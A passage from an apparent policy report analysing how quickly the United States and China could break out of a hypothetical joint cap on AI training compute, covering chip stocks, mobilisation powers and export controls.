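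The government came close to testing these powers in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and threatened to use the Act if it didn't. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Hegseth announced that he had designated the company a supply chain risk, according to an unsigned compilation, *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026). Other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. If the government needed only one willing company, it would therefore probably find one, but it couldn't count on a particular company.

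Washington might not need to compel anyone if a company is willing. Google could do the 10^27 FLOP run with a fifth of its own chips, and SpaceX could do it at Colossus 2 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent chips under contract. Washington would mainly have to lift the ban and promise not to prosecute. Shareholders could do little to stop Google or Meta, whose founders hold most of the votes.

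If several companies had to pool chips, two provisions of the Act that don't expire could help. One gives companies a legal defense if obeying an order makes them break other contracts, which would protect a cloud provider that dropped customers to comply. The other lets companies coordinate under government-approved voluntary agreements, with some protection from antitrust suits. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes a June memorandum in which Trump made the finding required for such agreements, in that case for munitions.

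### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a national AI program that might save some time. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to science. By December the Energy Department had signed agreements with 24 organizations, and insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The executive order, as quoted by Lockwood, calls for computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training." A government planning a breakout would have contacts at every important company and some experience working with them.

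But Genesis is mostly a research program. The Department of Energy says its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Skinner (2026) reports that the first 278 awards, in July 2026, shared up to $5 billion, and that universities led 168 of the projects and companies only 19. At Colossus 2's cost per H100e, the full $5 billion would build and equip about 156,000 H100e, but most of the money will go to other things. Even the program's computers depend on contracts with industry. GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* describes how Oak Ridge National Laboratory is leasing its new system instead of buying it.

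Trump has also shown interest in the government owning part of the industry. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that in June 2026 Trump spoke of making the public a partner in AI companies. A minority stake would give the government more influence, but it wouldn't by itself let the government redirect a company's chips.

### China's national compute network

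Beijing would have more trouble using chips together than obtaining them. A million H100e would fill about twelve sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus, and different companies own the chips. China's East Data, West Compute program should help, since it aims to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap power and to join data centers across the country into one network. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the program's progress.

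| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The plan first appears at the state planning commission |
| September 2020 | Pilot begins in Gansu province |
| February 2022 | Construction of eight hubs and ten clusters begins |
| October 2023 | A national agency opens that later coordinates much of the program |
| September 2024 | China's data centers reach 268 × 10^18 FLOP per second, near the 2025 target of 300 |
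| 2029 | Planned completion of the main national data infrastructure |

China's government can clearly get buildings and equipment installed on a large scale. But the total in the table measures computing power at 32-bit precision across all kinds of data centers, so it is a poor guide to AI chips. China is still far behind the United States in AI compute, although in 2023 a provincial technology department cited an estimate that China would overtake the United States in computing power by 2025.

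Much of what local governments built stood idle. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association that found the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were using only 34 to 41 percent of their racks, compared with a national target of 60 percent. Local officials had rushed to build, often without customers, because they wanted subsidies and cheap land was available. Many western centers ended up storing data. Zhongwei now pays builders only after they have found a client and installed the equipment.

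In a breakout, chips from elsewhere could go into those empty racks, in buildings that already have power. The network would be less useful. The association found no national technical standard for sharing work between sites, and software incompatibilities meant that some jobs couldn't run. A one-gigabit line between east and west costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month. Beijing could ignore the price, but the line would take about seven hours to send one copy of a model the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0. Distant sites would need much faster links to train a model together, or training methods that exchange data far less often.

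American companies have more experience training a single model across several data centers. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way. Because Google designs its own chips and software, it also avoids the mixture of incompatible systems that a Chinese project would have to use.

### Staff and secrecy

Neither government can run a training project without willing experts. The DPA exempts employment contracts, so Washington could give orders to a company but couldn't stop its engineers from resigning. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Breaking an international agreement on AI could provoke a stronger reaction, especially from researchers who had supported it for safety reasons. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), a post by a former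 engineer at a leading AI company, argues that such companies are much more temperamental than the steel plants Congress wrote the DPA for.

China couldn't make its engineers work well either, but refusing would be far more dangerous for them than for an American.

China could also keep the project out of its own newspapers. An American project involving several companies would probably leak within weeks, through staff, customers or court filings. A single company using its own research chips would have a better chance of hiding the run, since it wouldn't have to cut off any customers. But in China, taking chips from a dozen owners would interrupt many services, which foreign companies and intelligence agencies might notice.

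### Operation Warp Speed and the Chinese record

The best recent example of American mobilization is Operation Warp Speed, the program to develop Covid-19 vaccines. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, and six days later agreed to pay AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion. Regulators authorized the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 11, 210 days after the announcement. The government used the Defense Production Act to give vaccine contracts priority, but it relied mostly on money, buying doses before anyone knew whether they would work. It left the science to companies that had started months earlier. Distribution was slower than planned, reaching fewer than 3 million people by the end of the year when officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million.

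East Data, West Compute took 23 months to go from a first plan to the start of construction, and its planned completion is seven years after that. The program was meant to develop poor regions and had no emergency behind it, so its pace doesn't prove that China mobilizes slowly. A closer American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which took eight months to go from Trump's order to its first large awards. China can move very fast in an emergency, as it did in early 2020 when it built a 1,000-bed hospital in Wuhan in about ten days.

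China has had more difficulty making chips than building hospitals. Wuhan Hongxin, a company backed by local government, planned to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced chip factories, but dismissed its staff in 2021 without bringing a chip to market. Provinces competed to attract similar projects, several of which also failed.

American programs waste money too. Schadlow finds in *Rebooting Defense Production Act* that the Pentagon offices administering the Act are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Act's latest funding went to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

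### Do authoritarian governments mobilize faster?

China could probably mobilize faster when a task mainly requires people to follow orders. Beijing could save weeks by shutting down commercial services, emptying a building or keeping an engineer in the country without waiting for a judge.

Orders from Beijing help less with tasks that require skill or accurate information. To gather a million H100e, the government would need to know where the working chips are. Local officials who built data centers for the subsidies have reason to exaggerate what is in them, and owners of smuggled chips may have deliberately kept poor records. Orders also don't fix incompatible software.

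The distribution of chips probably matters more than the political system. If a Chinese company had a million H100e at one site, it could start about as soon as SpaceX, and perhaps sooner. If American chips were spread among a dozen unwilling owners, the US government might well be slower than China's.

### How long would mobilization take?

The ranges below are judgments, since neither country has done this. They assume the chips exist and the team already knows how it will train the model.

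| Source of chips | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| One company's own site | 2 to 8 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| About a million H100e from several owners | 2 to 8 months | 4 to 12 months |

A company using its own site would need perhaps one to four weeks to clear the chips, load the data and test the system. The rest of each estimate allows for political and legal delays, which are longer for the United States. If Congress had to repeal a ban and resisted doing so, the American estimate could be much higher.

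The American range for several owners runs from roughly the length of the steel case to the time Genesis took to make its first awards. China's lower figure matches the 122 days xAI took to build the first Colossus, the fastest large example. China's upper figure allows time for moving chips and making different systems work together, but assumes that existing buildings have enough power.

For a run of 10^27 FLOP, different rows of the table apply to the two countries. SpaceX could do the run at one site, so the United States would need 2 to 8 weeks to mobilize. A Chinese site the size of Horinger, running at 20 percent of its rated speed, could start within weeks but would take about two years to finish. A million H100e at the same efficiency would take 59 days, so China would finish sooner if it gathered that many chips first, even if gathering them took a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would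 take the Horinger-sized site only about a week, and China might start first because its government could use its authority more quickly.

A low stock limit would change the American figure most, because it might leave no company with enough chips of its own. Either government could shorten its mobilization time by drafting orders, signing standby contracts and standardizing the software at its data centers in advance. Unless the agreement banned such preparations, both could make them without breaking the cap.

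## Who would break out first, and would a cap freeze the American lead?

The United States would probably finish a forbidden model first under most kinds of cap, because SpaceX has more than a million H100e at one site and no Chinese company has nearly that many. If China could connect a million H100e in one cluster and run them at 40 percent of rated speed, it would finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, only three days longer than SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take. The American lead would then come almost entirely from mobilizing faster, since a company could prepare its own site in weeks but the Chinese government might need 4 to 12 months to collect chips from several owners.

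A run of 10^27 FLOP may no longer be large enough to beat the best existing models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took half that much compute to train. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If the largest runs grew at that rate from Grok 4's level, they would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. That figure depends on the speculative Grok 4 estimate, but it is a more realistic target than 10^27 FLOP for a country that wants a model stronger than any in use.

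Colossus 2 would need three and a half months for the larger run. Huawei's Horinger campus would need four years at 40 percent of rated speed, or eight years at the 20 percent that Chinese chips may reach in practice. Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in late December 2026 and bring the campus to 104,000 H100e, but even then the run would take three to six years.

### Gathering more chips or starting sooner

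China therefore has to pool its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank paper on export controls, argued that national totals matter less than the compute a country can concentrate in one project. It judged that China could already match a cluster of 100,000 chips and might keep pace with clusters of up to a million. It expected pooling to fail once a single model needed millions of chips, which could happen by 2030.

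The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, did a similar calculation in 2025. It put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. But if China put two-thirds of its chips into one national project while American chips stayed divided among companies, the largest American project would have only one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese one.

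Once China had a million H100e working together, adding more would help less than starting sooner. At 20 percent of rated speed, using all 1.8 million H100e inside China instead of one million would shorten the 4 × 10^27 FLOP run by three and a half months. Cutting mobilization from 12 months to 4 would save eight months.

Pooling chips would delay the start of training for the United States too. Gathering 5 million H100e from several owners might take 2 to 8 months, though it would cut training time from 105 days to 23. If mobilization times fell in the middle of their estimated ranges, pooling would save time only for runs above roughly 6 × 10^27 FLOP. For smaller runs, most of the American chip stock would not speed up a breakout.

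The size of the chip stock matters again for much larger runs. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take 19 months on 5 million American H100e. It would take four and a half to nine years on every chip now in China, and better mobilization could not make up the difference.

### Four caps, at signing and four years later

The table applies the breakout formula to four hypothetical caps. The forbidden run is 4 × 10^27 FLOP at both dates. The starting stocks are the estimated number of chips in each country at the end of 2025, 14.4 million H100e in the United States and 1.8 million in China. American chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed and Chinese chips reach 20 to 40 percent. The equal stock limit is 500,000 H100e per country.

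| Cap | When | United States | China | Who finishes first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run limit, chips stay in use | At signing | 4–5 months | 8–20 months | US, by 3–16 months | Chips at the largest site |
| | Four years later | 1–2 months | 4–14 months | US, by 2–13 months | Whether China has a very large site |
| Equal stock limits | At signing | 4–16 months | 9–26 months | Probably US (US by 22 months to China by 6) | New chips from Taiwan |
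| | Four years later | 4–12 months | 6–21 months | Less clear (US by 17 months to China by 6) | Chinese factories |
| Stocks frozen at present levels | At signing | 4–5 months | 8–20 months | US, by 3–16 months | Chips at the largest site |
| | Four years later | 1–5 months | 2–9 months | Probably US (US by 8 months to China by 3) | Preparation |
| Production halt, chips dismantled | At signing | 8–18 months | 16–51 months | Probably US, if allies help | Factories in Taiwan and South Korea |
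| | Four years later | 1–4 years | 2–6 years | Unclear | State of the factories, hidden chips |

The ranges combine the best assumptions for each country and then the worst, so results near the middle are more likely than those at the ends. The last row is the least certain, because nobody has tried to restart an AI chip industry.

Under a run limit, the United States could start the run at Colossus 2 almost at once. Four years later, it would probably have a much larger site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system in 2030 would need nine gigawatts, enough for about 7.5 million H100e at Colossus 2's power use per H100e. A site that size could finish the run in 16 days.

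The later figures for China assume that it has either one site with a million H100e or 5 million H100e that it still has to pool. A single large site matters more than another few million chips spread across the country because it would remove months of mobilization.

Under equal stock limits, the American breakout time depends mainly on chip supply from Taiwan. The United States would need less than two months to train the model with all of Nvidia's 2026 output, and almost eight months with no new chips. China could break out first if Taiwan's supply stopped, the United States mobilized slowly and Chinese chips ran as efficiently as American ones.

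China's chances of breaking out first improve over four years because its chip factories improve. In the later figures, China adds between 83,000 H100e a month (Epoch AI's projection for 2028) and a million a month (the low end of Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030). The United States adds between a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output and all of it. The low end assumes that the United States can make or secure at least that much without Taiwan. Both countries might add less than this, since a low cap on compute stocks would leave chipmakers with few customers and little reason to expand.

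Freezing stocks at present levels would preserve the American lead of eight to one in chips, but it would not protect the American lead in breakout time. Unless the agreement forbade it, China could spend the four years moving its chips into a few large sites and making their software work together, which would cut its mobilization time from months to weeks. The United States could keep its lead by doing the same, but it has less to gain because one of its companies already has a suitable site. To preserve today's breakout times, negotiators would have to restrict the size of clusters as well as the number of chips.

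Under a production halt, a country that had dismantled its chips and closed its factories would have to restart the factories before it could train anything. The first new chips would take 6 to 12 months to arrive, based on the figures at signing. The United States would be faster if Taiwan and South Korea reopened their factories for it, and might wait years if they refused. China could reopen its own factories without asking anyone, but they make far fewer chips.

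The figures are based on a guess that a restart after four years would take one to three years. Recovery would take much longer if the machines were also destroyed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries slow down AI together, proposes dismantling the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to build those machines, and dispersing the engineers. The commenter expects rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again to take 10 to 20 years.

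### Hidden chips and better methods

A reply to the commenter's proposal points out that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips gives its owner little advantage in a world full of data centers, but could be decisive where everyone else has given up their chips. By the breakout formula, 100,000 H100e would finish the run in three to six years, long before a rival could rebuild. The commenter answers that most chips would fail after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the scenario does not recommend a full shutdown because it would be unstable and hard to win support for.

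Equally thorough inspections would also leave the two countries with unequal hidden stocks. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. The missing 1.5 percent of today's stocks would be 216,000 H100e in the United States and 27,000 in China. If each country could run its hidden chips as one cluster at 40 percent of rated speed, the American run would take 18 months and the Chinese run 12 years. China would have to hide 12 percent of its stock to match the American hidden stock, which is conceivable because smuggled chips make up a quarter or more of what China has.

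Better training methods would shorten the run for both countries but would save more months for the one with fewer chips. If training efficiency tripled every year, then after four years the same model would take 1/81 of the original compute, or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Colossus 2 could train it in just over a day, and Horinger in two and a half to five weeks. Either country could then break out from a single site, and political delays of a few weeks could determine which finished first.

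That result assumes both countries have the same methods and want the same model. A country with more chips could instead use the better methods to train a stronger model and regain its advantage. A cap that restricted research would also slow the improvement in methods.

### The argument that a cap freezes the lead

*2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, argues in detail that a compute advantage can last, though it doesn't discuss a joint cap. According to the paper, the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. In the paper's favorable scenario, China doesn't get models equivalent to the American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

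The argument depends on a feedback loop in which more chips allow more experiments, the experiments lead to better methods, and the resulting models can help with the next round of research. Anthropic concludes that efficient methods multiply the value of compute but can't replace it.

If a cap froze chip stocks at present levels, this loop would continue with an American advantage of eight to one. In Gan's model of a pause, that advantage would make American research about 2.8 times as fast as China's. The United States could then increase its lead in methods without adding chips, unless the agreement restricted research or required both countries to publish it.

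China couldn't easily make up the difference with more people. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that if AI gave a company the equivalent of a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, progress would be only 25 times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for compute to test their ideas. On that model, having two to four times as many human experts would speed up progress very little.

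A run limit set below the size of existing models would freeze the lead in another way. American companies have already trained models far above the MIRI draft's limit and could keep using them, while Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents of the same size. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft gives up the American technological lead. The limit would stop the United States from extending that lead, but it would also deny China the usual way to close it. How long the gap lasted would depend on whether the draft's research restrictions kept Chinese developers from finding ways to train better models within the limit.

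Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, challenges the time frame of Anthropic's argument. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* notes that the company's chief executive had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic's new paper moves the date to 2028. Ding's research found that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI also takes a decade or more to affect national power, he argues, the benefits of export controls shrink, and the risk that the controls speed up China's own chip industry matters more.

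A reader of Ding's article objects that he doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI will soon improve itself very quickly. That is a fair criticism of his reply to Anthropic, since AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research. The objection is weaker when applied to a cap, because a cap is meant to postpone the decisive period. Even people who accept Anthropic's short timeline would then have to consider what happens over a longer one.

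In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected the crucial years to be 2027 and 2028, when China would still depend partly on smuggled chips. It added that China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. But the agreement in the project's own *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### What would happen to the lead without a cap?

A freeze would help China if the American lead in compute would otherwise grow, and most forecasts show it growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI expects a single Nvidia chip to run very low-precision arithmetic about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's best by next year, up from nearly 7 times today. Nvidia plans to start stacking processor layers in 2028, while Huawei's first AI chip made that way is due in 2030.

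Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* has China's share of the world's AI capacity rising from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, with the United States at a little under 70 percent. But it measures capacity in gigawatts, which understates the American lead because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. If Chinese data centers use as much power per H100e as Horinger, and American ones as much as Colossus 2, the forecast works out to about 19 million H100e in China and more than 200 million in the United States, a lead of about 11 to 1.

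By that measure, freezing stocks today would leave China better off than no cap would, because it would hold the American lead at 8 to 1. The conversion is rough, since both countries' chips will become more efficient. The American build-out could also slow. A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper calls the US lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition to data centers.

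The forecast also implies that China would want to sign such a freeze soon, while the United States could get a larger permanent advantage by waiting. Some American proposals already favor building up the lead first. The think tank IFP, for example, recommends extending it to give the country more time.

### The argument that a cap helps China catch up

The basic argument that China would catch up is that a cap stops the leader first. If the cap is set at the level of the best American models, American companies have to stop there, while Chinese companies can keep improving until they reach the same level. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason for China to accept the deal in *AI 2040*, since a country that is losing a race benefits from an enforced tie.

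China could catch up in models quickly. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates that the United States leads by 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and adopting American methods, and a halt would leave it with nothing new to copy. A shared cap at the American level would have a similar effect until China reached it.

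Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of *AI 2040*, describes a much larger shift. Under the plan, the two countries pause improvements in AI methods, but both keep adding chips, and researchers have to publish what they find. The American share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. This cuts the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one, and China also learns the best methods.

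Those additional chips would also make a breakout far faster. Forethought is concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. It cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes this process about five times as fast. In the scenario, compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would originally have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

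If those estimates are roughly right, a small head start would matter more than a lead in chips. A country that needed a month to mobilize could lose to a rival that had fewer chips but had prepared in secret. The speeds come from a model that assumes compute keeps accelerating research at the same rate, but bottlenecks might appear much earlier.

The plan has a safeguard that would restore much of the American lead if the deal failed. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. If one country cheated, the other would destroy its data centers, and the cheater would presumably retaliate. Each country would also keep chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute would return to about ten to one. Forethought doubts that China would carry out this threat, because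 destroying the data centers would do enormous economic damage and reduce China's compute from about half of the American total to a tenth. Even after the data centers were destroyed, China would still know the published methods, so it would be closer to the United States than before the deal.

The shares in *AI 2040* come from a scenario in which negotiators deliberately let China grow, so they are poor evidence of what would happen under a simple run limit that leaves export controls in place and Huawei short of memory.

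A longer cap gives China more time to build its own supply. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of spending about ten years catching up in chip production while keeping its models one to two years behind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China has two lasting advantages, a protected home market and enormous production capacity. Steady demand lets Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research, and no single Western market can match that demand.

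This part of the catch-up argument works only if a cap lets that demand continue. Under a run limit, Chinese companies could keep buying Huawei's chips to serve customers, and the factories could keep gaining experience. A strict stock limit would restrict orders to replacement chips. A production halt would end orders entirely, though it would also keep Nvidia's next designs from reaching the market.

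### A lead in models or a lead in breakout time?

The two arguments often describe different leads, one in models and one in chips, and the same cap can erode the first while preserving the second. A limit on training runs set at the level of the best American models would let China match those models within a year or so. But if export controls continued, the American chip stock would probably keep growing faster than China's, so the United States could still train the next, forbidden model months sooner. American officials looking at the models would think that China had caught up, while Chinese officials looking at the data centers would see that the United States could pull ahead again whenever it chose.

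Frozen stocks would have nearly the opposite effect. They would preserve the American advantage in experiments and probably in methods, while China could shorten its mobilization time by reorganizing the chips it already had. Forethought prefers a similar arrangement that would ban new chips and factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better methods, partly because switching later to building more chips would be easier than persuading countries to destroy valuable ones. It acknowledges that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

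Equal stock limits do the most to help China catch up. If each country were limited to 500,000 H100e, the United States would give up about 97 percent of the chips on its territory and China about 72 percent. The remaining American advantages would be more efficient chips, more experienced engineers and access to factories abroad, though that access would depend on other governments.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks this conflict over relative power is the main obstacle to an agreement. He argues that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would let China catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. He notes that *AI 2040* gives its own agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Both governments would therefore have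 good reason to judge any cap partly by where it would leave them if it failed.

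## Could US export controls continue under a joint cap?

US and allied export controls restrict sales to China of AI chips and of the machines and parts needed to make them, which protects much of the American lead in compute. The United States could keep these controls under a joint cap, and some kinds of cap would hardly conflict with them. But if a stock limit allows each country more chips than China now has, the controls could hold China below its limit for years while the United States gives up chips to comply. Selling China enough chips to reach its limit would fix that, but it would also shorten China's breakout time.

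### How the controls developed

The US government introduced the controls on October 7, 2022. They covered the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and the machines for making advanced chips. In October 2023, the government restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. In December 2024, the government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls.

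Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this policy "freeze-in-place" because it limited China to a fixed level of chip performance while American companies moved ahead. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration went further and told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20. In July it promised to grant the licenses. Officials argued that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. By that logic, the United States would sell China better chips as China's own improved, which Rhodium Group calls a "sliding scale".

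China had restricted exports of rare earths and the magnets made from them, and the commerce secretary suggested that the H20 licenses were a concession to get China to ease those restrictions. The treasury secretary had told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. Rhodium Group distinguished controls that the administration uses for bargaining from those meant to hold back China's chip industry, chiefly the controls on chipmaking machines. It expected the administration to keep the machine controls even if it allowed more chip sales to China.

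### Why few H200s reached the mainland

On January 13, 2026, the Commerce Department began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. Total exports of each chip model could reach half the number sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them to American users, so China could buy up to 850,000. A comparable AMD chip would bring the total to about 890,000 chips, with roughly half as much compute as all of China was estimated to have at the end of 2025. The government would also route the chips through American testing laboratories and tax them as imports at a quarter of their value.

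Beijing kept most H200s out without announcing a ban. According to CNAS, customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chips could not enter, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". This let Beijing loosen or tighten the restriction at will, and it protected demand for Huawei's chips. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) adds that officials reportedly approved some imports on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio.

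Nvidia did sell some H200s to China after Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be just under 100,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold the others earlier or may still own them. On November 17, its interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that the company's forecast now leaves out Chinese data center revenue.

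Morrison Foerster points out that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Chips stored there have therefore already passed the main US export barrier, and Beijing decides whether they go any farther.

### New controls on both sides

The United States tightened its export controls again just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19. The new rule deals mainly with remote access to chips abroad. It also makes it harder for foreign factories to show that an advanced chip is not meant for a data center, depending on where the chip's designer is based. This closes a route Huawei had used to get processors from TSMC through other design companies. The rule also formally cancels most of a January 2025 regulation, including its controls on model weights. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence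 Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

China had proposed controls of its own a month earlier. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies on the list, including designs for AI chips with stacked or side-by-side components. According to Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents built for defense or critical infrastructure.

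Other large models would need a license. 南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), a Chinese magazine article, lists three criteria, any one of which would trigger the requirement: at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has enough weights to need a license, although its estimated training compute is only a quarter of the compute threshold. But the draft exempts technology that a company has already released openly, which covers most of the best Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also doesn't cover access through apps and websites.

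The draft is not yet final, but the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) already requires companies to register before they sell or license the listed technologies abroad. Officials call the revision routine and say it does not target any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

These controls would do little to slow an American breakout, since American companies don't depend on Chinese chips or models. China's hold over rare earths gives it more leverage. The draft is more interesting as a sign that Beijing is willing to put a training-compute threshold in its rules, which a run limit would also require.

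Neither set of controls has stopped the two governments from talking about AI. In September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports no breakthrough on chips or rare earths and quotes Trump as opposing strong regulation of superintelligence. Talks on a compute cap would be harder to sustain alongside export controls because the cap would cover the same chips as the controls.

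### A limit China might never reach

Suppose both countries accept a stock limit of 10 million H100e. The United States has about 14.4 million at home and would have to give up 4.4 million. China has about 1.8 million and would be free to add 8.2 million, but US export controls would stop it from buying them.

China's factories couldn't make enough chips to reach the cap at their present rate. They are on course to make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If a fifth of its chips failed each year, China could never hold more than 5.5 million H100e at that rate, because failures would then equal production. If export controls continued, the cap would therefore restrict only the United States, while China would have signed a treaty and still be under what it regards as a blockade. Smuggling would bring China somewhat closer to the cap. With the output in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for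 2030, China could reach the cap in less than a year, but Epoch AI's central projection for 2028 is no higher than today's output.

Without the controls, 8.2 million H100e would equal little more than four months of Nvidia's 2026 production. The table compares the options three years after signing, for a very large forbidden run of 10^29 FLOP. It assumes American chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, Chinese chips reach 20 to 40 percent, and each country can use its whole stock for the run. It does not include the time needed to mobilize the chips.

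| Policy under a limit of 10 million H100e | Chinese stock after three years | Chinese training time | American training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all controls | 3.6 million | 2.2–4.5 years | 10 months |
| Sell monitored chips up to the limit | 10 million | 10–12 months | 10 months |
| Lift controls in stages, but stop halfway to the limit | 5 million | 19–30 months | 10 months |
| Control only sales to other countries | 10 million | 10–12 months or less | 10 months |

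For a smaller run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, China would need 8 to 20 months under current controls, including the time to pool its chips. If it had bought the 890,000 H200s that the January rule allowed and already had them running at one site, it would need 5 to 6 months, compared with 4 to 5 for the United States.

Other caps conflict less with export controls. A stock limit of 500,000 H100e is well below what China already has, and China's own factories could replace failed chips many times over. A run limit sets no number of chips for China to reach, so continued controls would only keep its breakout slower. A production halt would leave no new chips to sell, but controls on chipmaking machines would still affect how quickly China could restart and improve its factories.

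### Keeping all the controls

This option would suit an American government that wants to preserve its lead. Tang and Tran observe that the US government has never settled whether the controls are meant to cap what China can do, slow it down or only influence how it develops. A joint cap would force it to choose. A well-enforced stock limit could replace the controls if the aim is to keep China below a certain level of compute, but the controls would have to continue after the cap took effect if the aim is to stay ahead.

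The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while similar export controls were in force. From 1949, Western countries restricted sales of computers, machine tools and other technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. These restrictions remained in place when the first SALT agreements limited missiles and missile defenses in 1972, and when the two leaders signed SALT II in 1979.

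But the Soviet Union built its own missiles and didn't need Western goods to reach its limits. The 1972 agreement allowed it more land-based missile launchers than the United States, 1,618 to 1,054. The embargo mainly affected the quality of Soviet missiles. In 1972, the US government licensed the sale of more than 160 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings, and critics later said the machines had made Soviet missiles more accurate, though how much they helped is disputed. An embargo on AI chips affects both the quality of China's chips and whether China can reach the permitted number. The SALT precedent therefore supports continued controls under a low stock limit much better than under a high one.

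Continued controls would also keep pushing China to build up its chip factories. That would do little to help it break out in the first few years, but it would leave China less dependent on foreign suppliers if the cap collapsed after ten years.

### Selling chips but keeping the machines

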